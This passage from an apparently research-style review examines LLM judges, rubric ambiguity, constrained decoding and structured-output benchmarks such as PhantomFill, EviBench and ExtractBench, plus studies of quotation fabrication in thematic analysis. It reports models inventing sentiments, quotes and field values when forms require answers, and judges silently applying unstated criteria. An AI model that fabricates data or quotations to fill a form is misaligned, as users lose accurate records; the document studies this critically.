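Almost all of the unchanged verdicts were rejections, which suggests that these figures could have explanations other than the judge mostly ignoring the criterion.

Overlooked negation can explain only a small part of the result. A small model might read "does not recommend a specialist" as "recommends a specialist", but it would then keep its acceptances as well as its rejections. The judge changed at least 43 of Gemma's answers from accepted to rejected and left only eight accepted. The published counts imply that it reversed at least 84% of its acceptances for Gemma and at least 69% for Llama.

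The reversed criteria may be a bigger problem. For example, an answer that never mentions ambulances satisfies neither "advises the patient to call an ambulance" nor the reversed version, "advises the patient not to call an ambulance", so a careful judge should say no to both. A strict negation, "does not advise the patient to call an ambulance", would avoid this. The researchers manually checked the criteria to confirm that the meaning had been reversed, but an opposite of this kind can pass such a check. The judge may also simply tend to say no. The counts are consistent with either explanation.

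A companion experiment used no reversed criteria. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it, and the same judge assessed both. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing would give 25% for each. Some of Mistral's answers may have been faulty, but the judge looks weak even without reversal. Qwen2.5-7B dates from September 2024, so the experiment is poor evidence about the much stronger judges of late 2026.

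Newer work shows that the wording of the criteria does affect judges, though by varying amounts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely affected their accuracy.

Yorke found a much smaller effect with GPT-4.1. Telling it to put accuracy first, ahead of helpfulness, changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, only 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning the two prompts unchanged did on average. GPT-4.1 may already have put accuracy first without being told to, or the more accurate answer may usually have been the more helpful one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

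### Confidence under the wrong definition

A model may not report low confidence when the definition in the prompt is unsuitable. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives an example of how definitions differ. "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game, where insults disrupt play, but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

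In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same three researchers gave posts from five collections to nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each collection had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content, and in some runs the prompt contained a definition from a different collection. The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the averages.

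| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Shift in share of posts flagged (points) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter (narrow) | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Toxicity in games (broad) | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The models used the definitions, since they flagged fewer posts under narrow ones and more under the broad one. Such a consistent shift can bias any statistic computed from the labels. But the models' confidence hardly changed, and the highest average confidence in the table came with a mismatched definition. That definition also gave slightly better accuracy than the correct one, perhaps because the human labels in some collections do not closely follow their stated definitions.

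A model's confidence does not reveal the problem. A model can be rightly confident that "you are awful at this" is not hate speech and still give the wrong label for a games company that wants insults removed. Casanova and colleagues note in their discussion that the reported confidence reflects certainty given the instructions, and that the model has no way to detect that the user supplied the wrong ones.

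The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the official definition. Within a given collection, models with a closer match tended to be more accurate, with a partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and collection. Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the name of the task, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

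### Criteria that leave the decision open

Unlike the prompts discussed so far, many prompts contain no usable definition, so the model has to supply one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. For example, "quality" could mean how well the kettle is made or how well it boils water. A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, as when a shop asks which deliveries were "late" without saying whether an hour counts.

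A model that can enter only a single number can't answer "4 if you mean how it boils, 2 if you mean how it is made". It has to choose one meaning, and the number doesn't show which. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse" when it bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. They mention a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", a phrase from a new state law. In such a case, which books stay in the library depends on how the model interprets the phrase.

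They do not object to every such choice, since a model often has to pick an interpretation to be useful. People and institutions also pick interpretations, but a court or medical body usually gives reasons that others can contest, while a model applies one interpretation to thousands of items without explaining it.

Ambiguous criteria also make it harder to check LLM judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators usually combine several human ratings into one "gold" rating per item. If the criterion allows several reasonable readings, a judge that uses a different reading from the one reflected in the gold rating will appear to have made an error.

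*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case from the Thai bar exam in which a candidate gave the correct final answers and a sound analysis but did not name the section of the law. The grading rules do not settle how much to deduct for this omission. Three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points, while three LLM judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro) all deducted one tier for the missing section number. Someone who saw only the models' scores might conclude from their agreement that the rules were clear.

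Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in a larger study. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, as judges. On all seven collections with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. Among the human labels, 36.3% of the scores were 4 or 5, the top levels, but none of these judges gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels.

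One possible explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics did not contain. Rao and Callison-Burch call this exploratory, partly because they had rewritten the rubrics and did not test the judges with the raters' original instructions. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, used the same rubric for the essays and came within half a percentage point of the human raters' accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation.

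A rubric can also leave open how strictly to grade. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, all 12 models used the same rubric to give scores from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 below. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the difference in strictness. With the same rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

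#### When criteria conflict

A rubric can define every criterion precisely and still not determine which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and stays within twelve words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two of them.

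Suppose A meets two criteria weighted 0.35 each, and B meets the other two, weighted 0.15 each. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. In general, let x list A's score minus B's on each criterion, and let w list the weights. The rubric supports A only if w·x is positive for every set of weights it allows, and B only if w·x is always negative. Otherwise it supports no winner. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption this requires.

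Researchers tested GPT-6.1-sol on 200 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. When the prompt didn't mention trade-offs, the model named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. A second prompt added an explicit rule that an answer wins only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. With this prompt, the model named no winner in any of the 400 cases. The second prompt also asked for a different output format, so the rule may not explain the entire difference.

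Models that don't reason before answering sometimes failed to follow even an explicit rule. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the correct result on each criterion, so they only had to apply the rule. The rule banned majority voting, yet the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Some of these choices favoured whichever answer came first. But in the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one that won on more criteria. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

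Even with a clear rule, a judge's scores on individual criteria can differ from human judgments. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four human raters had agreed that each answer had some advantage. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol should have named no winner, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid responses. In all 16, it scored one answer higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. It had therefore followed the rule, but its scores differed from the raters' judgments of how helpful, truthful or harmless the answers were. Asking a judge to explain its scores may help locate such differences if the explanation is accurate, but judges' stated reasons can shift with irrelevant cues.

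### When the rubric leaves out something important

Adding something unrequested can also be right. Suppose a customer writes that a product arrived on time and at a fair price but gave them an electric shock, and the shop's rubric covers only price, quality and delivery. A model that returns only those three scores has followed its instructions, but the most important fact in the review may never reach anyone. Lowering the quality score to 1 would show that something is wrong but not what. It would be more useful to leave the requested scores as they are and report the shock in a separate note.

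*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows two terms from educational testing. "Construct underrepresentation" means that a rubric leaves out part of what it should measure. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that scores are affected by something the rubric isn't supposed to measure. The safety note reduces underrepresentation, but mixing safety into the delivery score would introduce irrelevant variance.

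*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design lessons, and its rubrics seem to have been too narrow. An LLM judge using standard rubrics found only small differences between the systems, less than 7% of the scale, but in written comments, expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness. The teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so the scales may have been a bigger problem than the judge.

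Models can help find missing criteria before the rating begins. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6-sol propose criteria for reviewing company documents, such as whether a summary states the total value of a contract. Across four test tasks, the proposals covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. But there were far too many proposals for a usable rubric, and the system's 60 highest-ranked proposals covered only 34.9%. Someone who knew the professionals' rubric could have chosen 60 proposals that covered the full 87.6%. A language model decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

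The experiments on conflicts and definitions suggest that evaluators quite often apply criteria that are not in their rubric, without saying so and without anyone having approved them, although Karkehabadi and colleagues write that "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". If the model mentions a new criterion in a separate note, the user can decide whether it belongs in the rubric. If it does, somebody has to define it and the model has to score every item on it, including the products it had rated without mentioning safety.

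## What fixed output formats prevent and what they cause

Many developers use constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output that breaks the schema. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* says developers need not worry about the model "omitting a required key, or hallucinating an invalid enum value". A key is the name of a field, and an enum is a field that accepts only values from a fixed list. With a suitable schema, constrained decoding would rule out the "trustworthiness" score in the kettle example, but not the invented 3 for price.

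### How constrained decoding works

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which tokens may come next after any partial output. At each step, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

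q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summed over all w in A, if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the online shop sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and returns, and each label is a single token. For one message, the model prefers a label that is not on the list:

| Label | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| delivery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| returns | 0.05 | 0.10 |
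| shipping-issue (not on the list) | 0.50 | 0 |

The probabilities of the three allowed labels add up to 0.50, so rescaling doubles each of them. The answer will now always be valid, but it may still be wrong. If the message is about a late parcel, masking has doubled the chance of the right label. If the customer is asking whether the shop ships to Norway, perhaps none of the three labels fits, but the model will still assign one of them.

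*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens the "feasible mass". Here it is 0.50. For another message, the model might give the three labels 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 from the start, with a feasible mass of 1. After masking, both messages have the same label probabilities, although the list suits the second much better. The software has to compute the feasible mass anyway and could record it, but the label doesn't show it. A low feasible mass doesn't prove that the list fits poorly, because "shipping-issue" may just be another name for delivery, or the model may be more likely to begin with a sentence than a bracket.

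Masking can also make a model look more certain than it was. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) measured this with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy. In the example above, it falls from 1.68 to 1.36 bits, although the model received no new information about the message.

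#### Labels with more than one token

Many labels consist of several tokens, and masking disallowed tokens one step at a time can favour a label to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the list contains "billing" and "shipping-cost". The model begins with "billing" with probability 0.40 and with "shipping" with probability 0.60. After "shipping", it continues with "-issue" 95% of the time and with "-cost" 5% of the time. The label "shipping-cost" therefore has a probability of only 0.03, compared with 0.40 for "billing".

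Both first tokens are allowed, so masking changes nothing at the first step. Once the output begins with "shipping", however, "-cost" is the only allowed continuation and its probability becomes 1. Constrained decoding then returns "shipping-cost" 60% of the time, even though the model rated "billing" about thirteen times as probable. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general rule for two valid outputs s and s′, where F is the product of the feasible masses along each output:

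P_con(s) / P_con(s′) = P(s) / P(s′) × F(s′) / F(s)

With "shipping-cost" as s and "billing" as s′, this is 0.03/0.40 × 1/0.05 = 1.5, the same as 0.60/0.40. To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model then completes a valid label.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining the answer generally improves it if the text before it stays the same, because probability moves from invalid outputs to valid ones. The arithmetic supports this, since each step divides the probabilities of the permitted options by a number no greater than 1, so a permitted label can become more probable but never less. In the example, "Billing" keeps its 0.40, and the wrong label gains only probability that would have gone to an invalid answer. But the argument assumes that the correct answer is on the list. The paper also finds that constraints on reasoning,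 as opposed to final answers, can help only under further conditions.

### Valid forms with wrong values

Output that follows a schema can still contain many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose output followed the schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of individual values wrong.

Two comparisons found that structured-output services can give worse results than ordinary prompts. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured-output mode. The share of attempts that gave valid output fell from 51% to 37%. Structured-output modes guarantee validity only for schemas that the provider's software supports. All of the providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs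 with a plain prompt, and this accounts for most of the net loss of 30 valid outputs.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a struggling model can skip a field or write null when it has only a prompt, but a grammar may force it to produce every mandatory field.

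The other comparison comes from *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for extracting data from images. On about 1,200 examples with schemas that both OpenAI and Google supported, all six models matched fewer fields with the structured-output service than with a detailed prompt, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The prompt contained rules for filling in missing values, which the reference answers also followed. If the service runs lacked those rules, that could explain part of the gap.

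### Forms that demand an answer the source does not contain

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, studied what models do when, as with the kettle's price, the source contains no answer. Thirteen models read social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. They then had to describe how people had reacted. Each model did this in three formats:

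- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **Form with an escape option:** every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **Form with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 for each form. Any concrete claim about the replies was a fabrication, so a script could score the forms without judging their content. Scoring the prose required an LLM judge, which agreed with a second judge on 93% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.61). The table shows how often the models fabricated a reaction.

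| Model | Prose | Form with escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Ten of the thirteen models fabricated in every trial with required fields. Each of these models had 40 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its fabrication rate extends down to 91%. Of the four frontier models, only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 used the escape option reliably.

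The 100% figures come from a form with required fields, which a model can't validly complete without fabricating. GPT-5.5's result therefore shows mainly that it always completed the form. Its 0% with the escape option is more informative, because it shows that the model could detect that the replies were missing and reported this whenever the form allowed it.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is convincing for GPT-5.5 and for Gemma 4 E4B, whose fabrication rate rose from 65% in prose to 100% in the form. It is much less convincing for Sonnet 4.6 and several of the small models, which fabricated nearly every time in prose, so their rates could hardly rise.

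#### Fixed choices and free text

A second experiment used 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the conversation it had only a note that the call had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials in the three formats. Within the required form, the rate depended on the type of field:

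| Field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, the model could write "no quote available". The sentiment field had no room for such a remark, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". Usman groups lists of minimum length with fixed choices as fields that can't hold a disclaimer, but the 3 out of 20 suggests that they often can when their items are text. (Models also invent quotations outside forms, where nothing stops them from declining.)

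The three Claude models never fabricated anything about the customers, although Sonnet 4.6 had made up a reaction in 90% of the required forms for the social media posts. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage attributing invented words to an individual more than generalising about a crowd. The request for a customer's exact words may also have made the problem more obvious. When the tickets included the transcript, all four frontier models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so they weren't just refusing to use the form.

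#### Instructions against guessing

Usman also tried a system instruction that told the model not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field. Opus 4.8 mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction.

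Each model had only ten trials, and ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The instruction and the form also conflicted, because a model could not follow the instruction without leaving the form incomplete. A team that adds a warning to its prompt and later switches to required fields could lose the benefit of the warning without noticing.

#### When the software enforces the form

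In these trials the prompt only asked for the form, so a model could still answer in prose. Usman therefore repeated the social media test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape option and in all trials with one.

In about 200 trials with the escape option, the models never used it for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, nine times in Qwen 2.5 7B and three times in Llama 3.1 8B. A typical output that used the option gave a "positive" sentiment, three themes and an invented quotation, with "insufficient_evidence" only in the controversy field. Usman interprets this as the models declining the option wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. The data don't establish this, since controversy may have been harder for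 the models to guess than sentiment.

A simpler reason an available option can go unused is the way masking redistributes probability. Suppose the shop adds "other" to its three labels, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 and gives "shipping-issue", which isn't on the list, 0.48. After masking, "other" has a probability of 0.02/0.52, or about 0.04. Masking divides the 0.48 among all the allowed labels in proportion to the probability they already had, so "other" gets little of it even when the list lacks a good label.

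#### The cost of refusing

Haiku 4.5 got its 0% on the social media posts by answering in prose in all 40 trials with required fields. Opus 4.8 answered in prose in 39 of 53. A person would find these answers honest, but a program that expects a form would treat them as errors. If the program retries until it gets valid output, it may eventually collect a fabricated form from a model that usually refuses.

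Opus 4.8 handled the support tickets better. It returned machine-readable output with its own fields: a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. These fields were unrequested and don't fit the schema, but a program can read them and set the ticket aside. Usman recommends training models to do this when they can't fill in a required field honestly. For users, the easier remedy is to add an escape value to every required field with fixed choices and check that their model uses it.

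PhantomFill used only synthetic English inputs and covered only two kinds of document. Usman reached the frontier models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. The results date from July 2026, and later models need testing.

### Escape options used too often

A model with an escape option can also make the opposite error and leave a field empty although the source contains the answer. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 3,182 questions about products in Chinese shopping livestreams. The models answered in a fixed form with a field for abstaining. Abstaining was correct for 668 questions, because the evidence was missing in 242 and contradictory in 426.

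| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 21.4% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.5 has the best figures in both columns, but it still abstained unnecessarily on about 407 questions and correctly on about 648, so nearly 40% of its abstentions were mistakes. The two Qwen models abstained more often when they had enough evidence than when they didn't, which made their abstentions a misleading sign of missing information.

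Training can considerably change how often a model abstains. After Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on pairs of examples with the same question but different evidence, it abstained on 89.1% of the questions where it should have and on 11.2% of those it should have answered. The low abstention rates in small open-weight models are therefore not fixed by their size. The researchers kept the test material separate from the training material, but both came from the same kind of livestream, so the improvement may not carry over to other forms.

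### How benchmarks score a blank

A model can respond to missing information by writing null, leaving out the field or inventing a value, and benchmarks differ in how they count these responses. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that contain a value, fields that contain null and fields that are absent from the output. They call an error an omission when the document has a value and the model leaves out the field, and a hallucination when the correct entry is null and the model supplies a value. They separate the two because omissions lose true information and hallucinations add false information.

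An unrelated benchmark with the same name treats them alike. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including one sold by their own company, LlamaIndex, which came first. They score a missing field exactly as if it contained null:

| Correct entry | Model's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | correct |
| a value | a different value | error |
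| a value | null or no field | error |
| null | null or no field | correct |
| null | a value | error |

Suppose a form has ten fields, six filled in and four blank. One system misses one of the six values and leaves the blanks empty. Another reads all six correctly but invents a value for one blank. Both score 0.9, although only the second has put a false value in the database. An output with no fields at all would score 0.4, because the four blanks would count as correct. Some of the tax returns in the benchmark have schemas with more than 1,300 fields, many of them for schedules that the taxpayer may not have filed, so correct blanks can make up a good part of the score.

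The benchmark gives models credit for leaving blank fields blank, and its prompt for general-purpose models includes the instruction "Use null for fields not present in the document." Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on densely printed forms. On scanned forms, the correct entry for an unticked box is "false", but for a box on a page missing from the file it is null.

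SO-Bench has the opposite rule. When a required field has no answer in the image, its prompt tells the model to use the schema's own default value if there is one. Otherwise the model has to write a placeholder:

- "#" for text
- 0 for a number, or the lowest permitted value if the schema sets a minimum
- "false" for a yes-or-no field
- 1 January 1970 for a date
- the first option for a field with fixed choices

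The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values. The two instructions are consistent if everyone who uses the output knows the convention. A "#" is easy to recognise as a placeholder, but a "false" or the first option on a list looks like an ordinary answer. Under these rules, the correct price score for the kettle would be 1, the lowest value on the scale. If four of ten reviews gave the price an average score of 4 and the other six didn't mention it, the ten scores would average 2.2.

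Usman's script would count such an entry as a fabrication, but SO-Bench would count it as correct. A benchmark score for extraction therefore means little to a user with a different rule for missing values.

### Fields that models add or drop

JSON Schema, the standard that most of these services use, allows undeclared fields unless the schema's author sets "additionalProperties" to false. Zhang and colleagues' software set it to false automatically for GPT-5.4 Nano.

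Benchmarks can miss extra fields as well. The main measure in SO-Bench is the share of reference fields that the model matched, so a model could add fifty fields without lowering its score, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The conformance rate for relations has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't count omissions.

SO-Bench also checks whether the output fits the schema, which catches some additions. In one example, a small model that Feng and colleagues had trained for the task mistook the schema's title for a field and returned it as an extra entry. The output failed the check, although some of its values were correct. Omissions vary widely between models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 returned 99.6% of the expected fields and GPT-OSS returned 85.3%.

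*HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors from a project to build a dataset on cold spraying, a process that forms metal coatings and parts by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. The researchers instructed OpenAI's o4-mini to fill in 144 fields for every experiment in the scientific literature. The model found 3,366 experiments in 1,074 articles, but some of its output left out required fields or added new ones.

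A missing field could mean that the article omitted the detail or that the model overlooked it. An extra field could contain irrelevant information, or the right information under the wrong name, such as "Laser_PWR_Value" for "Laser_Power_Value". When an output had both missing and extra fields, the researchers' software compared their names and matched those with a similarity of at least 0.8. This corrected the data for 78 experiments from 36 articles.

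Some additions fitted the schema. The form had open fields for anything that belonged nowhere else, such as "Powder Morphology Other". The model often filled them with summaries of information it had already entered in other fields, while human labellers left them empty. The model also added whole records. It produced twelve entries from an article about six experiments by listing strength and hardness separately, and it recorded two results that another article had only cited from earlier work. All of these numbers were real, so checking them against the articles would have found nothing wrong.

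After the automatic repairs, 40 articles still had missing or unexpected fields, so the researchers reviewed them by hand. Eight contained no suitable experiments, and in the other 32 the researchers found 122 experiments that the model had missed. They also checked 20 articles that their software had not flagged. One had no suitable experiments, and in the other 19 the model had missed 11. The flagged articles may have been longer and harder, but the wrong field names were evidently a useful warning of missed experiments. Constrained decoding would have corrected the names without recovering the experiments, and the researchers would have had less reason to look for them.

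## Quotations and evidence that are not in the source

Analysts often ask a model to attach a quotation from the source to each code or score. In the kettle example, the model could support its score of 2 for delivery with "The kettle came two days late", but the source contains nothing to support its 3 for price. Quotations also make the output easier to check, because searching for a phrase is quicker than rereading an interview.

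In thematic analysis, researchers code passages and then group the codes into broader themes. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) lists easier tracing, better auditability and fewer hallucinations among the reasons for tying each code to an excerpt. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), each row of the codebook contains an excerpt, its codes and a justification. Researchers in *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) also asked for the transcript and line number. When their tool returned a nearly verbatim phrase, one of them rejected it and insisted on the speaker's exact words, "it is easy to remain stagnant there".

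But the quotation itself can be wrong. A model might invent one for the kettle, such as "the lid does not close", or alter a real one so that it describes the kettle as arriving two weeks late. It might also take "great value for money" from another customer's review and use it to support the price score. A search of all the shop's reviews would find that phrase, so the search must be limited to the review the quotation is attributed to.

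### A test of Copilot and a reply

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested Microsoft Copilot on five open datasets about health care and health policy. Other researchers had already published an analysis of each dataset, which allowed a comparison. In September 2024, the team uploaded each dataset with a single prompt that asked for a complete thematic analysis in at most 800 words, with four to eight themes, quotations for each theme and the number of participants behind it. They ran the prompt three times per dataset and assessed the first output.

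The team searched the dataset for each quotation, first as a whole and then by key words and three-word sequences. They called a quotation correct if it was verbatim, modified if some words had changed but the message was the same, and fabricated if all or part of it did not exist in the data. The table gives the average percentages over the five datasets, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Quotations | Copilot | Human researchers |
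|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.0% (43.4) | 79.1% (27.1) |
| Modified | 6.5% (9.3) | 6.2% (11.2) |
| Fabricated | 57.5% (44.5) | 14.8% (20.5) |

One passage in the article gives Copilot's fabrication rate as 44.5%, but that number is the standard deviation in the article's table. The rate is 57.5%, which the abstract rounds to 58%.

The standard deviation is so large because the results differed greatly between datasets. The average counts in the article imply that Copilot produced 58 quotations in total, of which 33 were fabricated. On one dataset, interviews about older employees in health care, all 14 quotations were correct. On the other four datasets, 33 of 44 quotations (75%) were fabricated.

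One fabricated quotation began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland", which sounds more like an analyst's summary than something a person said in an interview. Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of the data, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. Its output never included the number of participants who supported a theme.

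The figure of 79% for the human researchers is probably too low. One research team had deposited only 15 of its 54 interviews, and Jowsey and colleagues counted quotations they could not find in those 15 as potentially fabricated. But missing transcripts do not explain every problem. In a study with a complete dataset, the published version of a health worker's remark added "cleaning used masks" to a list of precautions, and another published quotation could not be found at all.

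*Correction*, a November 2025 notice by Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure, which contain the individual quotations, the comparison of themes and a chart of quotation accuracy. The notice describes the original files as incorrect but doesn't explain the errors, and it announces no change to the article's text or percentages. A recount of the quotations would need the replacement files.

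The following month, De Paoli argued in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) that the poor results came from the design of the test. In De Paoli's view, the prompt combined too much material with too many tasks, and the researchers should have revised it after seeing the output. De Paoli therefore repeated the analysis on one of the five datasets, which covers parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and practitioners who work with such parents.

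GPT-4o read one interview at a time and returned only initial codes, each with a description and a quotation. This produced 273 codes. Later prompts merged duplicates and grouped the rest into themes. De Paoli looked up 21 of the quotations and reports finding all of them verbatim. On the same dataset, Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotations and modified the other.

"Verbatim" is slightly too strong here, because four of the 21 quotations left out words. De Paoli regards this as ordinary editing and gives a similar example, in which the model shortened a practitioner's remark about the lack of childcare. The original study's article also gives that remark in shortened form. Jowsey and colleagues might have classed the four quotations as modified, but not as fabricated.

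| | Jowsey and colleagues | De Paoli |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Microsoft Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o through its programming interface, December 2025 |
| Material per prompt | a whole dataset | one interview |
| Task | complete analysis in one step | codes first, themes later |
| Prompt | piloted, then fixed | adapted from earlier studies |
| Datasets | five | one |
| Quotations checked | all 58 | 21 of 273 |
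| Fabricated | 33 | 0 |

The two results are compatible. A model can select quotations without inventing most of them, but most of the quotations in a plausible analysis produced from a single upload may still be invented. De Paoli's explanation fits Copilot's reliance on the first few pages. But the tool, the prompt, the amount of material and the division of the task all changed, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. Giving Copilot one interview at a time would be a better test. The dataset with 14 correct quotations shows that a single large prompt doesn't always lead to fabrication.

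De Paoli's sample is also small. Even if the 21 quotations were chosen at random, tracing all of them is compatible with about 40 of the 273 being untraceable.

The wording of the request may matter as well. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans for children with special needs. Its prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not explicitly require exact copying. On ten synthetic interviews, 38 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 40 quotations were verbatim, compared with 15 of GPT-5.4's 32. Ignoring differences in punctuation raised GPT-5.4's count to 19. GPT-5.4 may have paraphrased the other 13 because of the prompt's wording, so they are weak evidence that it invents things.

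### Exact matching and its false alarms

The simplest check searches the source for the exact quotation. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) turns the results into a rate:

Grounding rate = N_exact / N_evidence × 100

Here N_evidence is the number of quotations the model returned, and N_exact is the number of those that occur word for word in the corresponding report. The rate does not account for codes without a quotation, so a model that returns fifty codes and two quotations, both exact, scores 100%.

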